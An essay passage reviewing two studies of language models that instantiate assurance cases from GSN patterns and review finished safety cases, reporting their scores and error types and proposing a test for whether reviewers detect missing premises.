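If patterns encourage form-filling, software that fills them in could make the problem worse. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to produce finished cases from patterns translated into a list of logical statements. The main tests covered an underwater vehicle, an infusion pump, a messaging server and a collision-avoidance system for drones. The researchers scored each result by its similarity to a case that people had written from the same pattern.

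Without a pattern or other guidance, the models' best median score for similarity of meaning was only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical. Given a pattern, facts about the system and one worked example, both models reached a median of at least 0.9 for the drone system, but only 0.73 and 0.57 for the infusion pump. Two experienced raters gave the cases produced this way average marks between 2 and 3.8, on a scale from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

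Many errors arose where a pattern lets part of the argument repeat an unspecified number of times. The human-written case for the underwater vehicle had 24 elements. In one comparison, GPT-4o's version had 42 and GPT-4 Turbo's had 18. GPT-4o's was larger partly because it developed two goals that the human authors had left undeveloped. The study treats this as a mismatch in size, but in a real project it could be the most serious error. If a model replaces the diamond that marks a goal as undeveloped with plausible text that has no real evidence behind it, the case looks more complete but hides a gap.

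Scoring by similarity also gives no credit for identifying gaps in a pattern. The pattern for the drone system, which concerns security, includes the assumption "All relevant threats have been identified". A model that copied this sentence would match the human version, but it would score lower if it replaced the sentence with an undeveloped goal and a list of doubtful threats, even though a security reviewer might well prefer that.

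### Language models that review finished cases

In *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed four GSN cases written by people. For each case, the models applied the four steps of SCSC's review method, from understanding the argument to attacking it. They ran each step five times with each of three prompt styles, producing 960 reviews in total.

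The models found many real faults. DeepSeek-R1 found that the infusion pump's safety case gave no support for the claim that the pump's designers had dealt with overinfusion, and GPT-4.1 found every duplicated label in the same case. But all four models sometimes missed undeveloped goals, which should be among the easiest gaps to find. They also reported faults that didn't exist. For example, Gemini reported that two goals with the same label both lacked support, when one of them had plenty. Other reported faults concerned documents that the case cited but the models had not received.

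Each model also rated the quality of the cases. Agreement between the models was close to chance, with values from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One person scored the usefulness of the models' reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The best average was 1.55 for checking an argument's form and 2.7 for criticising its reasoning. Small differences in these scores mean little, because there was only one scorer and no list of known faults to compare the reviews with.

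Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are far more capable and would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the scores are a poor guide to what a developer could expect today. The experiments' design is a more important limitation, because neither can show whether a model would detect a premise that the pattern itself omits.

In the review study, the more detailed prompts told the models to report each problem with the label of the GSN element it affects. This works well for a goal with weak evidence, but a premise missing from the diagram has no label. A model could attach the complaint to a higher goal, for example by objecting that G2 ignores tampered training images, but nothing in the format prompts it to look for missing premises. DeepSeek-R1's example of a defeater questions whether one set of test logs can support two goals, which is a sensible doubt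 about elements already in the diagram.

A language model may be well placed to find missing attacks. Its training data probably covered stickers on road signs and poisoned datasets, which many specialists in braking distances have not read about. If someone asks it directly how an attacker could make the stop-sign detector's top claim false, it will very likely mention both. A harder test is to ask it only to review the safety case and see whether it still mentions them.

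Researchers could measure how well reviewers spot a missing premise by removing a known one from several finished cases, redrawing the diagrams to hide the gap, and counting how often each reviewer asks for it. The reviewers should include safety engineers and security specialists as well as models. Researchers should also count each reviewer's other objections, because if a model lists the missing premise among 40 possible problems, a tired engineer may dismiss it along with the other 39.
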